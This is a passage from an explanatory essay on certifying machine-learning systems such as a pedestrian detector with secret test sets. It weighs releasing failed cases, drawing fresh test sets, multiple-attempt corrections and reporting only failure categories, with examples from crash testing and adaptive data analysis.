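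In a longer run with up to seven attempts, the model passed every hidden check on all 30 tasks. A program then searched for remaining errors in at most two rounds per task. Each round, it tried up to 320 further strings, chosen close to the words in the description and the limits of the expression, added up to four errors to the test, and gave the model one chance to repair them. At the end, 7 of the 30 expressions (23%) still contained errors. At least ten must have been wrong when they first passed, because the search added 80 counterexamples in all and could add at most eight per task.

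The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 30 is wide, from about 10% to 42%, and the study covers only one model. It also doesn't show how much of the problem is overfitting, because 24 strings might have missed the same errors in expressions the model wrote without feedback. Because the program searched where errors were likely, 23% is the share of expressions with at least one known error, not the rate at which they would fail in ordinary use.

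Some of the errors may even be in the reference answers. One description asked for text that contains "dog", a character or a numeral. The model's expression originally accepted any string containing "dog", but after the search it accepted only the word "dog" on its own or a single letter, digit or underscore, so it rejected "hotdog". The counterexamples had moved the model closer to the reference answer but further from the natural meaning of the request.

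### Separate cases for repair and certification

Developers can train on counterexamples without spoiling the certification test if the counterexamples come from outside the test set. Before submitting the detector, the developer can search for failures in development data, such as recorded drives, staged scenes and simulated traffic. They can study these failures, retrain on them and rerun the same cases as often as they like, because no certificate depends on the result. The certifier's 200 images remain secret, so the score on them still estimates the true pass rate.

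The certifier could help by having a team search a separate collection for failures and give the developer everything it finds, as long as the team never draws on the certification set. The developer would then get real counterexamples from an outside examiner without using up any of the certifier's 200 cases.

But a search can find a failure only if its source material can produce the case that triggers it. The Berkeley program could not have revealed a fault with buses, because its library held only cars. If nobody thought to add fallen pedestrians to the simulator, and none appears in the recorded drives, the only known example may be in the certification set.

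The certifier can then release the failed cases, retire the set and test the repaired detector on a new one. The certifier may as well release all 200 images, because the other 176 would show the developer how the failures differ from similar scenes that the detector handled correctly. The only reason to withhold those 176 is that they could still serve as a regression test.

As a compromise, the certifier could release only the image of the fallen pedestrian and continue to certify on the other 199. It would then be reusing the set with limited feedback, so it would need statistical safeguards.

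### When a hazard justifies retiring the set

A replacement set takes money and time, so the certifier needs a way to decide which failures justify one, based mainly on how much harm each failure could do. In some of the 24 images, the detector marks a person who isn't there. Braking for nobody can cause a rear-end collision, but it is usually less dangerous than failing to brake for someone on the road.

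It also matters whether the developer could find the failure independently. A developer who suspects a problem with low sun can photograph crossings on any clear evening, but few developers would come across a person lying on a crossing. The case for release is therefore strongest for failures that are serious and rare. The certifier can usually keep common failures secret, since the developer can still find them independently.

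The urgency depends on whether cars on the road already have the fault. If the detector is new, failing the test keeps it out of traffic, and the certifier can keep the old test set private until a new one is ready. If an earlier version with the same fault is already in use, people are at risk, and the certifier should release the image at once, even if this delays the next certification. The developer may also have to restrict or withdraw the system, because retraining takes time and may not work.

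A certifier can have a stronger duty to disclose failures when a detector passes than when it fails, because a detector that passes will go on sale. If it passes with 190 of 200 cases right, the certifier knows of ten scenes it handles wrongly. If the detector misses a person lying on the crossing in one of those scenes, keeping the scene secret protects a future test but puts people who will encounter this detector in traffic at risk.

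Even after the developer has trained on the image, a fresh test set will probably not show whether the repair worked, because 96% of such sets contain no fallen pedestrian. The certifier needs a separate requirement and test for this hazard, using scenes that the developer has not seen, for example with dummies in varied positions on a test track. To support a pass rate above 99% on such scenes, the system would have to handle 299 independent scenes without an error, while a rate above 90% would require 29.

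## The case for new test data at every attempt

If the certifier draws new cases for the second attempt, it can give the developer all 200 old ones, including the fallen pedestrian, and it no longer matters whether the repaired detector has memorised them. Of the four ways to proceed, this one needs the fewest assumptions about the developer's behaviour but the most data.

### The argument against a fixed certification set

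Nessler and colleagues call it a fallacy to certify AI systems on a fixed test set, even one that experts have carefully assembled. They trace the idea to research benchmarks, which are fixed public datasets that researchers use to compare network designs and training methods. Benchmarks suit that job because everyone works under the same conditions. But a certifier has to decide whether a particular model works in a particular application, and a comparison of methods does not show this.

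Product developers also have more freedom than researchers working on a benchmark. They may add difficult cases to the training data by hand, give some images more weight or generate artificial ones, and Nessler and colleagues defend these practices as good engineering. But they argue that this freedom makes it impossible to rule out a leak from a fixed test set, so the certifier could not vouch for the score even if no leak had occurred. They therefore want the certifier to draw the test cases at random after the developer has finished training.

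If certifiers could keep test data perfectly secret, a weaker rule than collecting new cases after each submission would be enough. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) describes best practice as either using a test set for only one final test or hiding it from the developer completely. A certifier could do both by collecting 2,000 cases in advance, keeping them secret and using a different 200 for each attempt. The only advantage of collecting the cases after submission is that nobody has to trust the certifier to keep them secret.

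TÜV AUSTRIA offers a commercial certificate based on these ideas. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presented the first version of its audit catalogue, the list of requirements that its auditors check. That version required a representative test set and did not allow even a small change to a certified model without a follow-up audit. It covered only models that learn from examples with known correct answers, and only the lower two of four risk levels, which would have excluded a pedestrian detector because its errors can kill. The current catalogue adopts the principles of Nessler and colleagues and forbids the development team to inspect the test data in any way.

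This support is less independent than it seems, because Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms also co-wrote the 2021 paper, and Doms works for TÜV AUSTRIA. Winter and colleagues offered to send the catalogue on request, but *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) reports that the full version is not public and that other auditors therefore cannot use it directly.

### What the certifier needs before drawing new cases

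Nessler and colleagues name three requirements for a valid test: a definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements, and a statistical test on independent random samples. These requirements matter even more when the certifier draws a new set for every attempt, since each set has to represent the same traffic.

The definition of the application domain is a written description of the operating distribution. TÜV AUSTRIA asks for three parts, which for the pedestrian detector might be:

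- the intended use and conditions, such as passenger cars approaching marked crossings in Austrian towns, at any hour and in any season;
- the technical requirements for the input, such as the camera's resolution and its height above the road;
- the sampling procedure, meaning the steps by which a third party could collect one random case after another.

The sampling procedure is easy to get wrong. Suppose it tells engineers to "choose a crossing at random and photograph one approach". One engineer picks crossings from a map, so a quiet suburban crossing is as likely to be picked as the one outside the main station. Another picks random car journeys and uses the crossings on them, so busy crossings appear more often. Both could claim to have followed the instruction, but if the detector has trouble with crowds, the second engineer will measure a lower pass rate.

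*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how large such differences can be. A system that tells cats from dogs recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94% accuracy on average, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the system's accuracy there is 90.7%. If the requirement were 90%, the first tester would pass the system and the second would fail it, although neither had made a mistake.

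Wiesbrock proposes describing the domain with a probability model. For an automatic train, engineers list the features of a scene, such as the weather, the track and the signals, and state how often each value occurs and how the features depend on one another. A program then draws scenes in those proportions. This makes the mix explicit, so two certifiers can use the same one. But the mix is accurate only if the engineers enter accurate frequencies, and someone still has to find or stage an image for each scene. If nobody lists people lying on the track, the program will never draw such a scene, whereas a random sample of real journeys might include one.

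EU law does not yet settle what a representative test set is. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points to Articles 10(3) and 10(4) of the AI Act, which deal with whether the test data suit the system's intended purpose. Nessler and colleagues criticised the 2023 draft because it never mentioned random sampling. In their view, calling a test set "sufficiently representative" means nothing unless someone drew it at random from a defined distribution after training.

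The minimum performance requirements should come from a risk analysis. In classical engineering, a risk analyst usually takes a component's failure probability as given. Nessler and colleagues argue that for a learned model, the analyst has to decide what failure probability is acceptable, and the test then checks whether the model meets that requirement. The certifier also fixes the significance level in advance, as in the binomial test.

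### What fresh sets cost

Suppose the certifier wants the score to be within ε of the true pass rate at every one of T attempts, with probability 1 − δ. For a fresh set of n cases, the probability of a larger error is at most 2e^(−2nε²), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. If each attempt may use up an equal share δ/T of the total risk, each set needs the same ln(2T/δ)/(2ε²) cases as a single set for T models fixed in advance, and all T sets together need

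T · ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²).

With ten attempts, an error of two percentage points and a 5% risk, this comes to about 7,500 cases per attempt, or 75,000 in all. Allowing 20 attempts would raise the size of each set only to about 8,400, because T is inside a logarithm, but the total would more than double. Reducing the error has a larger effect on set size, since halving ε quadruples the number of cases. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* gives the formula and an example with ε and δ both at 0.01, where ten attempts take 380,000 cases in all. The paper describes this as prohibitively expensive and uses fresh sets as the baseline for its own method, which reuses one set.

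Labelling may take less time than collecting the images. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, found that many users of their testing system could supply 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month. At two seconds per label, two to four engineers can produce that many in a day, and one person could produce 75,000 in about 42 hours. But marking every pedestrian in a street scene takes longer than two seconds, and Buchsbaum and colleagues use pedestrian detection as their example of a test that is costly to create and annotate. Each image also has to come from a separate approach to a crossing. If a test car passes 20 crossings an hour, one set of 7,500 images takes 375 hours of driving.

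Nessler and colleagues accept that the effort is large but consider it unavoidable in many applications. Some of the effort isn't wasted, because the developer can use each set after the test. Renggli and colleagues release old test sets for this purpose. By the tenth attempt, the developer of the pedestrian detector would have received nine sets with 67,500 labelled images in total, which may be more than the original training data.

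The ease.ml/meter paper notes that developers cannot always draw new samples when they need them, especially in medicine and in detecting anomalies in physical systems. A hospital that sees 40 patients a year with a certain disease can't provide data from 200 new ones for a developer's next attempt, however much the developer pays.

### The correction for repeated attempts

Fresh sets stop the developer from fitting the detector to the test, but they do not stop a poor detector from passing by luck. Suppose a detector has a true pass rate exactly at the limit, and the certifier tests it at the 5% level. It fails 95% of the time. If the developer submits it ten times, and the certifier draws a fresh set each time, the probability that it passes at least once is

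1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

No test data has leaked here, and the developer has not changed the detector. With sets of 200 cases, the chance of a lucky pass is 3.2% per attempt, but the chance of at least one lucky pass over ten attempts is still 28%.

The problem arises because a detector needs to pass only one attempt. A certifier can set several requirements in a single attempt without creating this problem, because a detector that falls short of one requirement would still need luck to meet it.

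The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of attempts. With ten attempts, the certifier tests each one at 0.5% instead of 5%. The probability of at least one wrong pass cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities of a wrong pass on each attempt, so it is at most 5%. This holds even if the developer builds each new detector in response to earlier failures, as long as every attempt uses new test data.

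For sets of 200 cases, the correction raises the pass mark from 188 to 191, which also makes good detectors more likely to fail. A detector with a true pass rate of 94% has about a 58% chance of reaching 188 but only a 23% chance of reaching 191. With 400 cases, its chance of passing at the stricter level rises to about 55%, so ten attempts would take 4,000 cases.

This is far below 75,000 because the binomial test only has to establish that the rate is above 90%, and this detector is four points above that. The larger figure guarantees that every score is within two points of the true value, whatever that value is. A detector at 92% would need roughly 2,500 cases per attempt for an 80% chance of passing. The number of fresh cases needed therefore depends heavily on how far above the requirement the developer can get before submitting.

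Before the first attempt, the certifier has to decide how to divide the 5%. Dividing it equally among ten attempts penalises a developer who needs only two. The certifier could instead allow 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second and half the previous share for each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts the developer makes. For certified systems that developers keep updating, TÜV AUSTRIA suggests a variant in which every version has its own share of the risk. If a version passes, its share carries over to the next one, and if it fails, the share is lost. All of these schemes rely on an honest count of attempts. A developer who fails with one certifier and starts again with another has made two attempts, even if each certifier knows of only one.

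### Scheduled one-time tests

Developers can share a fresh test set if they all take the test at the same time. Buchsbaum and colleagues describe a scheme in which the certifier tests models only on dates announced in advance, perhaps once a year. Every developer submits before the date, the certifier runs all the models on one new set, and nobody sees results until every model has been run. No model can depend on the set, so the 7,500 cases needed for a single attempt are enough to test ten detectors. The certifier can then publish the whole set.

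Their example is the SAT, the American college admission test. In 2017 the College Board tested 1.8 million students on seven dates, using a different form on each date, which averages about 257,000 students per form. Few companies build pedestrian detectors, so each would save much less, and a company that was the only entrant on a date would save nothing.

Testing many models at once also makes it more likely that one passes by luck, and Buchsbaum and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction here too. A developer might object that this raises the pass mark just because competitors have entered. Whether to correct for competitors depends on what the certifier promises. It has to count every entry if it promises that all certificates from one date are probably sound. If it promises only a small risk of error for each company's product, it can count that company's entries alone, including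 multiple versions of one detector and attempts on earlier dates.

The main drawback is that a developer who fails an annual test in March and repairs the detector by May has to wait ten months for a certificate. If the repair is to a new product, the developer loses sales. If cars already on the road have the fault, drivers may have to wait for an update that would make them safer. More frequent tests shorten the wait, but each one needs a new test set.

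### Rare hazards and comparisons between attempts

Even large random sets contain few examples of rare hazards. A set of 7,500 cases will contain 1.5 fallen pedestrians on average, and more than one set in five will contain none. A separate test for such a hazard would need new scenes for every attempt, and staging them costs more than recording ordinary traffic. Random sampling also does not cover inputs designed to fool the detector, because these do not come from ordinary traffic. Nessler and colleagues accept that deliberate attacks need other tests.

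Results from different sets are also hard to compare. If a repair raises the true pass rate from 88% to 92% and each version is tested on its own independent set of 200 cases, the repaired detector will still score lower than the old one about 8% of the time because its set happened to be harder. The seasons can make this worse. A set collected in December will contain far more darkness than one collected in June, and if the definition of the domain covers the whole year, neither set is a valid sample of it. The certifier would have to either collect cases for a year before each decision or draw them from a locked store filled over the year, which would still require trusting the lock.

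The certifier judges each score against the requirement, so the pass decision doesn't require a comparison with earlier attempts. A certifier who wants to know whether the repair worked can also run the old detector on the new set. The old detector is as independent of these cases as the repaired one, and the extra run needs no new labels. If the old detector gets 175 of the new cases right and the repaired one gets 189, the improvement can't be due to an easier set.

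## The case for reporting only general characteristics of failures

A certifier can tell the developer what kinds of scene the detector fails on and keep the 24 failed images secret. The developer then knows what to repair but can't fit the detector to those particular images.

AMLAS (Hawkins et al.) warns in Note 32 that developers who can see the verification data are likely to work around specific samples instead of improving how the model generalises. Its goal is a model that is robust to the whole class of failures, so the certifier can describe that class to developers without revealing the sample.

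### From 24 failures to a failure report

For the pedestrian detector, the procedure could have five steps:

1. Before the test, the certifier writes down the failure categories and a rule for deciding which images belong to each.
2. After the test, it sorts the 24 counterexamples into these categories.
3. It reports only categories with at least five failures, and gives the number in a coarse band, such as "5 to 9" or "10 or more".
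4. The developer collects new images in those categories, retrains the detector and checks it on internal test data.
5. The certifier tests the new detector on cases that the developer has not seen.

The certifier fixes the categories in advance because categories invented after looking at the failures tend to fit those particular images. If three of the 24 failures happen to show people with umbrellas, "umbrellas" will look like a category. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, also begin with a list, an idea they take from software testing, where engineers name typical defects, such as division by zero, then write tests likely to reveal them. For machine learning, they name a class of defect, check whether the test data cover it, and collect more if not. Their aim is to find more faults, not to limit what developers learn, and a test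 set built this way can't estimate the true pass rate. But a certifier can use such a list to categorize the failures found in a random sample.

Each category needs a rule that two people would apply in the same way. "Low sun" might mean that the sun is in the picture and less than 15 degrees above the horizon. If an image fits two categories, the certifier needs an order of priority, also fixed in advance. Suppose the sorting gives this result:

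| Category | Cases in the set | Failures | Band in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun in front of the camera | 25 | 12 | 10 or more |
| Person partly hidden by a vehicle or post | 30 | 6 | 5 to 9 |
| Night | 20 | 2 | none |
| Nobody at the crossing | 60 | 2 | none |
| Person lying or sitting on the road | 1 | 1 | none |
| Anything else | 64 | 1 | none |

Low sun is almost certainly a real weakness. If the detector failed 12% of the time in low sun, as it does over the whole set, it would fail 12 or more of 25 cases only about once in 100,000 tests. The evidence about partly hidden people is much weaker, because a category with the average failure rate would show six or more failures in 30 cases about one time in seven. The certifier should report that this evidence is weaker, or the developer may spend weeks on a fault that doesn't exist.

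The minimum of five keeps the certifier from describing a single image as a category. The bands matter most if the certifier uses the same set again. If the report gave exact counts, a developer who changed one setting and saw the low-sun failures fall from 12 to 11 would know that the change had fixed one image, and could learn a lot about the set by repeating this. With three possible results for each of six categories, the certifier can send at most 729 different reports. Having fewer possible reports tightens the statistical bound on how far the next score can exceed the true pass rate.

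If the certifier always applied the minimum, the report would also omit the most dangerous failure, the person lying on the crossing. The certifier should therefore make an exception for serious hazards and report that the detector may not recognise people lying on the road. This would do little harm to the test, because repairing the fault would add only half a percentage point to the score on the old set and would cause no bias on a fresh one. The developer can stage dozens of such scenes with dummies without knowing what the original looked like.

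In the fourth step, the developer does much the same as the AMLAS team that collected more sunlit images. But that team could inspect its failures freely because they came from internal test data. Here only the certifier inspects the images, and the developer receives a conclusion it cannot check. The detector might actually be failing because of long shadows, not glare, and someone looking at the failures might notice this. The developer can still find it out by photographing crossings on clear evenings, running the detector on the new images and studying where it fails.

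In the fifth step, reusing the old 200 images would bias the result, even though the developer hasn't seen them. This set happens to contain too many low-sun failures, so it will exaggerate the benefit of repairing them even if the developer knows only the words "low sun". Keeping the images secret prevents memorisation but not this bias. To avoid it, the certifier needs a fresh set, or strict limits on feedback if it reuses the old one.

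### How much detail to give

A good report on the pedestrian detector might read: "The detector did not meet the requirement. At least ten failures involve a low sun in front of the camera, and in most of them the detector misses a person. It performs clearly worse in this light than in other light. Between five and nine failures involve people partly hidden by vehicles or posts, but this may be due to chance." An engineer can tell from this what kinds of scenes to photograph, and thousands of different scenes would fit each description.

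A report that "the detector performs poorly in difficult visibility" is too vague, and helps the developer little more than the single word "failed". "Difficult visibility" could mean fog, rain, darkness, glare or a dirty lens, and a developer who guesses wrong will buy the wrong data.

A report can also be so specific that it reveals the test case: "The detector misses a woman with a red pushchair on the crossing outside the main station, at about six on an October evening, with the sun just above the tram wires." The developer could go to the station with a pushchair and take almost the same picture. Training on it would have much the same effect as training on a near-duplicate from the same video, even though the certifier never released a file.

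The University of York's guidance supports both giving developers details of failures and withholding them. In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson write that verification results should be comprehensible, which includes giving enough information about any violation for people to fix its underlying causes. AMLAS, which Calinescu and Paterson helped to write, calls it imperative to hide information about verification data from the developers. Read strictly, that would rule out even the words "low sun", since they are information about the data. But under AMLAS, developers may also go back to their data or training if verification shows a model falling short under some conditions, which they could hardly do without knowing the conditions.

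The two demands conflict most over combinations of conditions. Hawkins and colleagues want verification evidence to cover the relevant dimensions of variation, such as weather and time of day, and their combinations. Their road-sign example has seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion, which makes 392 combinations for each sign. If the certifier sorted 200 pedestrian images this way, it would have about one image for every two combinations, so reporting on each combination would amount to reporting on each image. Sorting by weather alone would put nearly 30 images in each group on average.

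Neither document explains how to satisfy both demands, but reporting failure categories is a reasonable way to do so. Ashmore and colleagues also want results to relate to the system's real surroundings. For an autonomous car, they consider robustness to changes in weather more meaningful than robustness to changes in image contrast. Reporting failures by weather suits a certifier who wants to keep the test images secret, because a developer can look for more examples of a kind of weather without seeing them.

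The certifier also has its own reason to sort failures by their general characteristics. Burton (2022) argues in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that testers need to understand the causes, types and distribution of errors before they can have much confidence in a measured failure rate. If a certifier finds that half the failures involve low sun, it knows that its estimate depends heavily on how many low-sun scenes it happened to sample.

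### Results by category in SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports results by category for a working pedestrian detector, part of the SMIRK braking demonstrator. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the model tested it on 208,884 simulated images. They reported results for the whole set and for eight categories, which the team had chosen partly for technical reasons and partly to check for unfairness. SMIRK also has an anomaly detector, which rejects objects that don't resemble the training data so that the car won't brake for a cube or a pyramid. The table gives the share of pedestrians that SMIRK found.

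| Category | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| Closer than 50 m | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| 50 m or further | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Running | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| Walking | 97.6% | 96.5% |
| Partly outside the picture | 84.0% | 78.1% |
| Men | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Women | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Children | 93.9% | 93.6% |

The overall figure was 97.9%, but the results by category show that SMIRK was weaker on children and on people at the edge of the picture. The team recorded both weaknesses in a log of known errors so that engineers could design other parts of the car to respond to them. SMIRK still met its requirements, which apply only within 80 metres.

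Some of the category names are misleading. A developer who read only "children" might collect thousands of close-up pictures of children, although SMIRK has little trouble with those. With the anomaly detector, it found 99.4% of children within 80 metres. It missed 4,329 images of children in total, 4,035 of them at more than 80 metres. The team attributes the misses to distant children taking up few pixels. "Small figures at long range" would have been a more useful description, but someone had to compare the results by distance to find it.

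The result for men is even more misleading. The anomaly detector rejected many men whom the pedestrian detector had found. But the team used different simulated figures for development and verification. The training data contained two men, one in casual clothes and one in business clothes, while the only man in the verification data was a construction worker. SMIRK may well have failed because of the construction worker's appearance, in which case more pictures of men in suits would not help. The certifier could not have given a more useful description without revealing the test figure, because all 69,292 images in the category showed him. A minimum count should therefore apply to independent cases, not images.

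Readers can also use the exact figures to infer how the categories overlap. Without the anomaly detector, SMIRK missed 165 pedestrians closer than 50 metres and 165 at the edge of the picture. These are almost certainly the same images, so nearly all the close misses happened at the edge. The SMIRK team had no reason to hide this, since it published the whole safety case. A certifier who wanted to protect the test set could have prevented the inference by reporting ranges instead of exact counts.

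### Developers may repair only what the certifier reports

The main objection to reporting failure categories is that developers will work on those categories and neglect everything else. If the reported category is low sun, for example, the detector gets better at low sun even in scenes that nobody has photographed, which it would not do by memorising images. But the certifier cannot assume that it has improved in any other condition.

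Carmakers have done something similar in response to crash tests. In 2012 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crashes new cars and publishes ratings, introduced a small overlap test, in which a quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. IIHS tested only the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver but not always a passenger. According to its *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these earned a good rating afterwards.

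IIHS later crashed seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings on the passenger's side. One would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the Toyota RAV4, which did worst, the barrier pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver-side test, and the door came open. In the Nissan Rogue, the difference was 10 inches. Both vehicles looked different on the two sides under their bumper covers. The Subaru Forester and the Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also did substantially worse on the passenger's side.

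Part of the gap has causes other than manufacturers building for the test. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals make the driver's side stiffer in any car, and IIHS thinks the smaller differences, in the Hyundai Tucson and the Honda CR-V, could be normal variation between tests. IIHS had also encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that meant they could improve more cars quickly. But results from the older moderate overlap test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier, suggest that incentives mattered. The RAV4 and the CR-V did about equally well on both sides in that test. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, but countries where people drive on the left also use the moderate overlap test and hit the other side of the car, so a manufacturer that sells worldwide has to protect both sides.

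Manufacturers had made cars safer on the tested side, the driver's. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compared driver deaths in frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020. After adjusting for vehicle type and weight and driver demographics, it found that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The benefit in small overlap crashes is probably larger, because crash records do not identify them and the comparison had to include all frontal crashes. However, a good rating was little evidence of how well a car protected the passenger.

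Training on selected categories can have the same effect on machine-learning models, and can even make them worse at other things. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) examines this in language models on three tasks: judging sentiment, recognising paraphrases and answering questions about a text. The researchers used test suites that group cases by the ability each one checks, such as understanding that "The movie was not good" is negative. They trained models on some groups and tested them on others.

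Fine-tuning on the suites greatly improved results on new cases from the groups used in training. But performance on the other groups and on ordinary data sometimes fell, and some models learned solutions that passed the tests but failed catastrophically on ordinary data. Luz de Araujo and Roth avoided these failures by mixing ordinary examples into the training, which also improved results on the groups left out. A developer who has collected low-sun images should therefore retrain on a mixture of these and ordinary scenes. However, the developers in this experiment had actual cases from the test suites, while a failure report would give them only the names of the groups.

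### Full retests and withheld categories

The certifier's best protection is to retest everything, not just the reported categories. Suppose low-sun scenes make up 10% of traffic and the old detector handles 60% of them. After retraining, it handles them all, but its pass rate in the other 90% of traffic drops from 91% to 88%. A certifier who tested only low-sun scenes would find no failures. The overall pass rate is now about 89%, and the detector would pass a test of 200 fresh random cases less than 2% of the time.

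A test set drawn at random from the operating distribution weights every condition by how often it occurs, including those nobody thought to make into a category. Developers who improve performance only in low sun get credit only for low sun's share of traffic. If they still meet the 90% requirement, they deserve the certificate. Overfitting to a category therefore threatens the pass decision mainly when the test consists of a list of conditions, as the crash tests do, or when the certifier reuses the old set.

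Random testing still leaves rare conditions almost untested, so the certifier may want a separate requirement for some categories. It then has to test all of those categories at every attempt, because retraining can undo earlier repairs. This takes a lot of data. To show a pass rate above 90% in each of ten categories, the certifier would need at least 290 cases, even if the detector made no mistakes.

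Extending a test to the neglected category seems to work. A year after the study of small SUVs, IIHS (2017) published its first ratings for the passenger's side and required a good or acceptable result for one of its awards. Of the first 13 midsize cars rated, ten were good, one was acceptable and two were marginal. Comparing these results with those of the seven SUVs does not measure the improvement, because they are different kinds of car. But by 2023, IIHS reported that virtually every car it tested earned a good rating on both sides.

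The certifier can also leave some categories out of every report and track the detector's performance on them. If the detector improves greatly in the reported categories but stays the same or gets worse in the withheld ones, the developer has probably fixed only the reported failures. Luz de Araujo and Roth measured overfitting this way. The SMIRK team also used its only child figure solely for verification, so the result for children came from a kind of pedestrian absent from the training data.

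Withheld categories give only a weak signal when the sets are small. If a category has 20 cases and its pass rate falls from 90% to 80%, the certifier can expect only two more failures. A detector still at 90% would have at least four failures about 13% of the time. The certifier gets a clearer comparison by running the old and new detectors on the same cases, or by combining several withheld categories.

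Withholding a category also means not telling the developer about a known fault. The certifier might accept this for false alarms caused by advertising posters, but not for people lying on the road. Even for a harmless category, withholding works only while the developer doesn't know which category it is. If the certifier fails a detector because of posters and gives the reason, the developer will work on posters, and the certifier has to withhold something else next time. A full retest doesn't have these drawbacks, so withheld categories are best used as an additional check.

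### Can developers repair a system from a description?

All this assumes that a developer can repair a detector nearly as well from the description "low sun in front of the camera" as from the 12 images. No published experiment seems to test this directly by giving some developers the failed cases and others only a description, then comparing their repaired systems on new data. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy found that a language model repaired far more of its answers when given the failed cases than when given only a count of failures, but they didn't test descriptions of the kind of failure.

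*Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) provides the nearest evidence. It corrected a language model with written rules such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". One part of the system estimates whether a rule applies to a text, and another determines what follows from it. The rule should therefore change the model's judgement of a review that calls the tacos "the bomb", but not of a sentence about police finding a bomb in a restaurant.

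Murty and colleagues tried such rules on several datasets and compared them with ordinary fine-tuning on three. Two rules raised the model's accuracy on restaurant reviews that mention stars from 93.1% to 94.5%. Rules about slang raised accuracy on reviews containing slang from 89.1% to 93.2%. In the third dataset, the model had to decide whether a text describes two people as married, and seven rules raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 65.5 to 72.9. Fine-tuning needed more than 100 labelled examples to match the rules on the star reviews and the marriage texts, but only 16 on the slang reviews. Fine-tuning on more slang reviews made the model worse at sentences that used the same words in their ordinary sense, whereas the rules did not change its results on them.

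These results suggest that a short description can be as useful as many examples. But the examples were not specifically cases that the model had got wrong, so the experiment doesn't compare descriptions with counterexamples. The team also wrote the rules after reading 10 to 20 of the model's errors, access that a certifier would deny the developer. They measured the improvement on the same datasets, although this probably made little difference because each dataset had thousands of texts. Their system could also apply a written rule directly, while the developer of a pedestrian detector has to turn a description into new images.

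A correct description can still do harm if a system applies it in the wrong places. When Murty and colleagues used seven rules about marriage one at a time, six of them lowered the F1 score because the system often applied a rule to texts that it didn't fit. The system usually chose a suitable rule only when all seven were available. A developer who is told only "low sun" could make a similar mistake, for example by training the detector to expect a person wherever there is glare. The detector would then find more of the people it had missed, but the vehicle would also brake for empty crossings on sunny evenings.

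## The case for reusing one certification set with limited feedback

A certifier who cannot get new cases for every attempt could keep using the same 200 and restrict what the developer learns from them. Keeping the cases secret is not enough, since even the words "low sun" can lead to a repair that scores higher on the old set than it would on new cases. But a short report limits how closely the developer can fit the repair to the set. Adaptive data analysis, a branch of statistics, studies what happens when someone analyzes the same data repeatedly, choosing each analysis based on earlier results. It shows that the fewer different reports the certifier could have sent, the less the next score can exceed the true pass rate.

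### Counting the possible reports

Suppose the certifier's failure report is b bits long, so it can take 2^b different forms. The developer builds one particular detector in response to each possible report, so at most 2^b detectors could be resubmitted. In principle, the developer could list them all before the certifier draws a single case, and the resubmitted detector would be on that list whatever happened in the test.

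For any one detector on the list, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of scoring ε or more above the true pass rate on n independent cases to e^(−2nε²). The probability that this happens to at least one detector on the list is therefore at most 2^b · e^(−2nε²). If we set this equal to δ and solve for ε, we get

ε = √( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the resubmitted detector scores no more than ε above its true pass rate. Dwork and colleagues prove a general version of this description-length bound. If the probability of an error is at most β for every fixed report, then for a report that depends on the data it is at most β times the number of possible reports.

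The bound holds under three conditions. The cases must be independent draws from the operating distribution. Before the test, the certifier must decide which reports it can send and how the results determine which one it sends, because otherwise nobody can count the possible reports. The developer must learn nothing about the set except through the report. The bound holds even if the developer tries to exploit the report, because the developer still has only 2^b detectors to choose from.

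The table shows how far the next score could exceed the true pass rate, in percentage points, with δ = 0.05.

| Failure report | Bits (200 cases) | Limit with 200 cases | Limit with 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.7 | 1.7 |
| "Passed" or "failed" | 1 | 9.6 | 1.9 |
| The exact score | 7.7 | 14.4 | 3.4 |
| Six categories, each in one of three bands | 9.5 | 15.5 | 3.1 |
| Up to three of 50 failure categories | 14.35 | 18.0 | 3.6 |
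| The numbers of the failed cases | 102 | 43 | 43 |

The first row shows ordinary sampling error, and a one-bit report adds less than a point to it. A certifier who may name up to three of 50 categories has 1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 = 20,876 possible reports. The resulting limit with 200 cases is 18 points, which is too large to be useful for a 90% requirement, but with 5,000 cases it is small enough to work with.

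A larger set does not help if the report lists the failed cases. A detector that fails 12% of 200 cases fails 24, and identifying them takes 102 bits because there are about 6 × 10^30 ways to pick 24 cases out of 200. At the same failure rate, a set of 5,000 has 600 failures, and listing those takes about 2,640 bits, so the report grows as fast as the set. The bound counts everything a report could convey, including information the developer can't use. If the certifier numbered the images at random, a first list would reveal little beyond how many failed, but the developer could learn more by changing one setting, resubmitting and seeing which numbers have disappeared.

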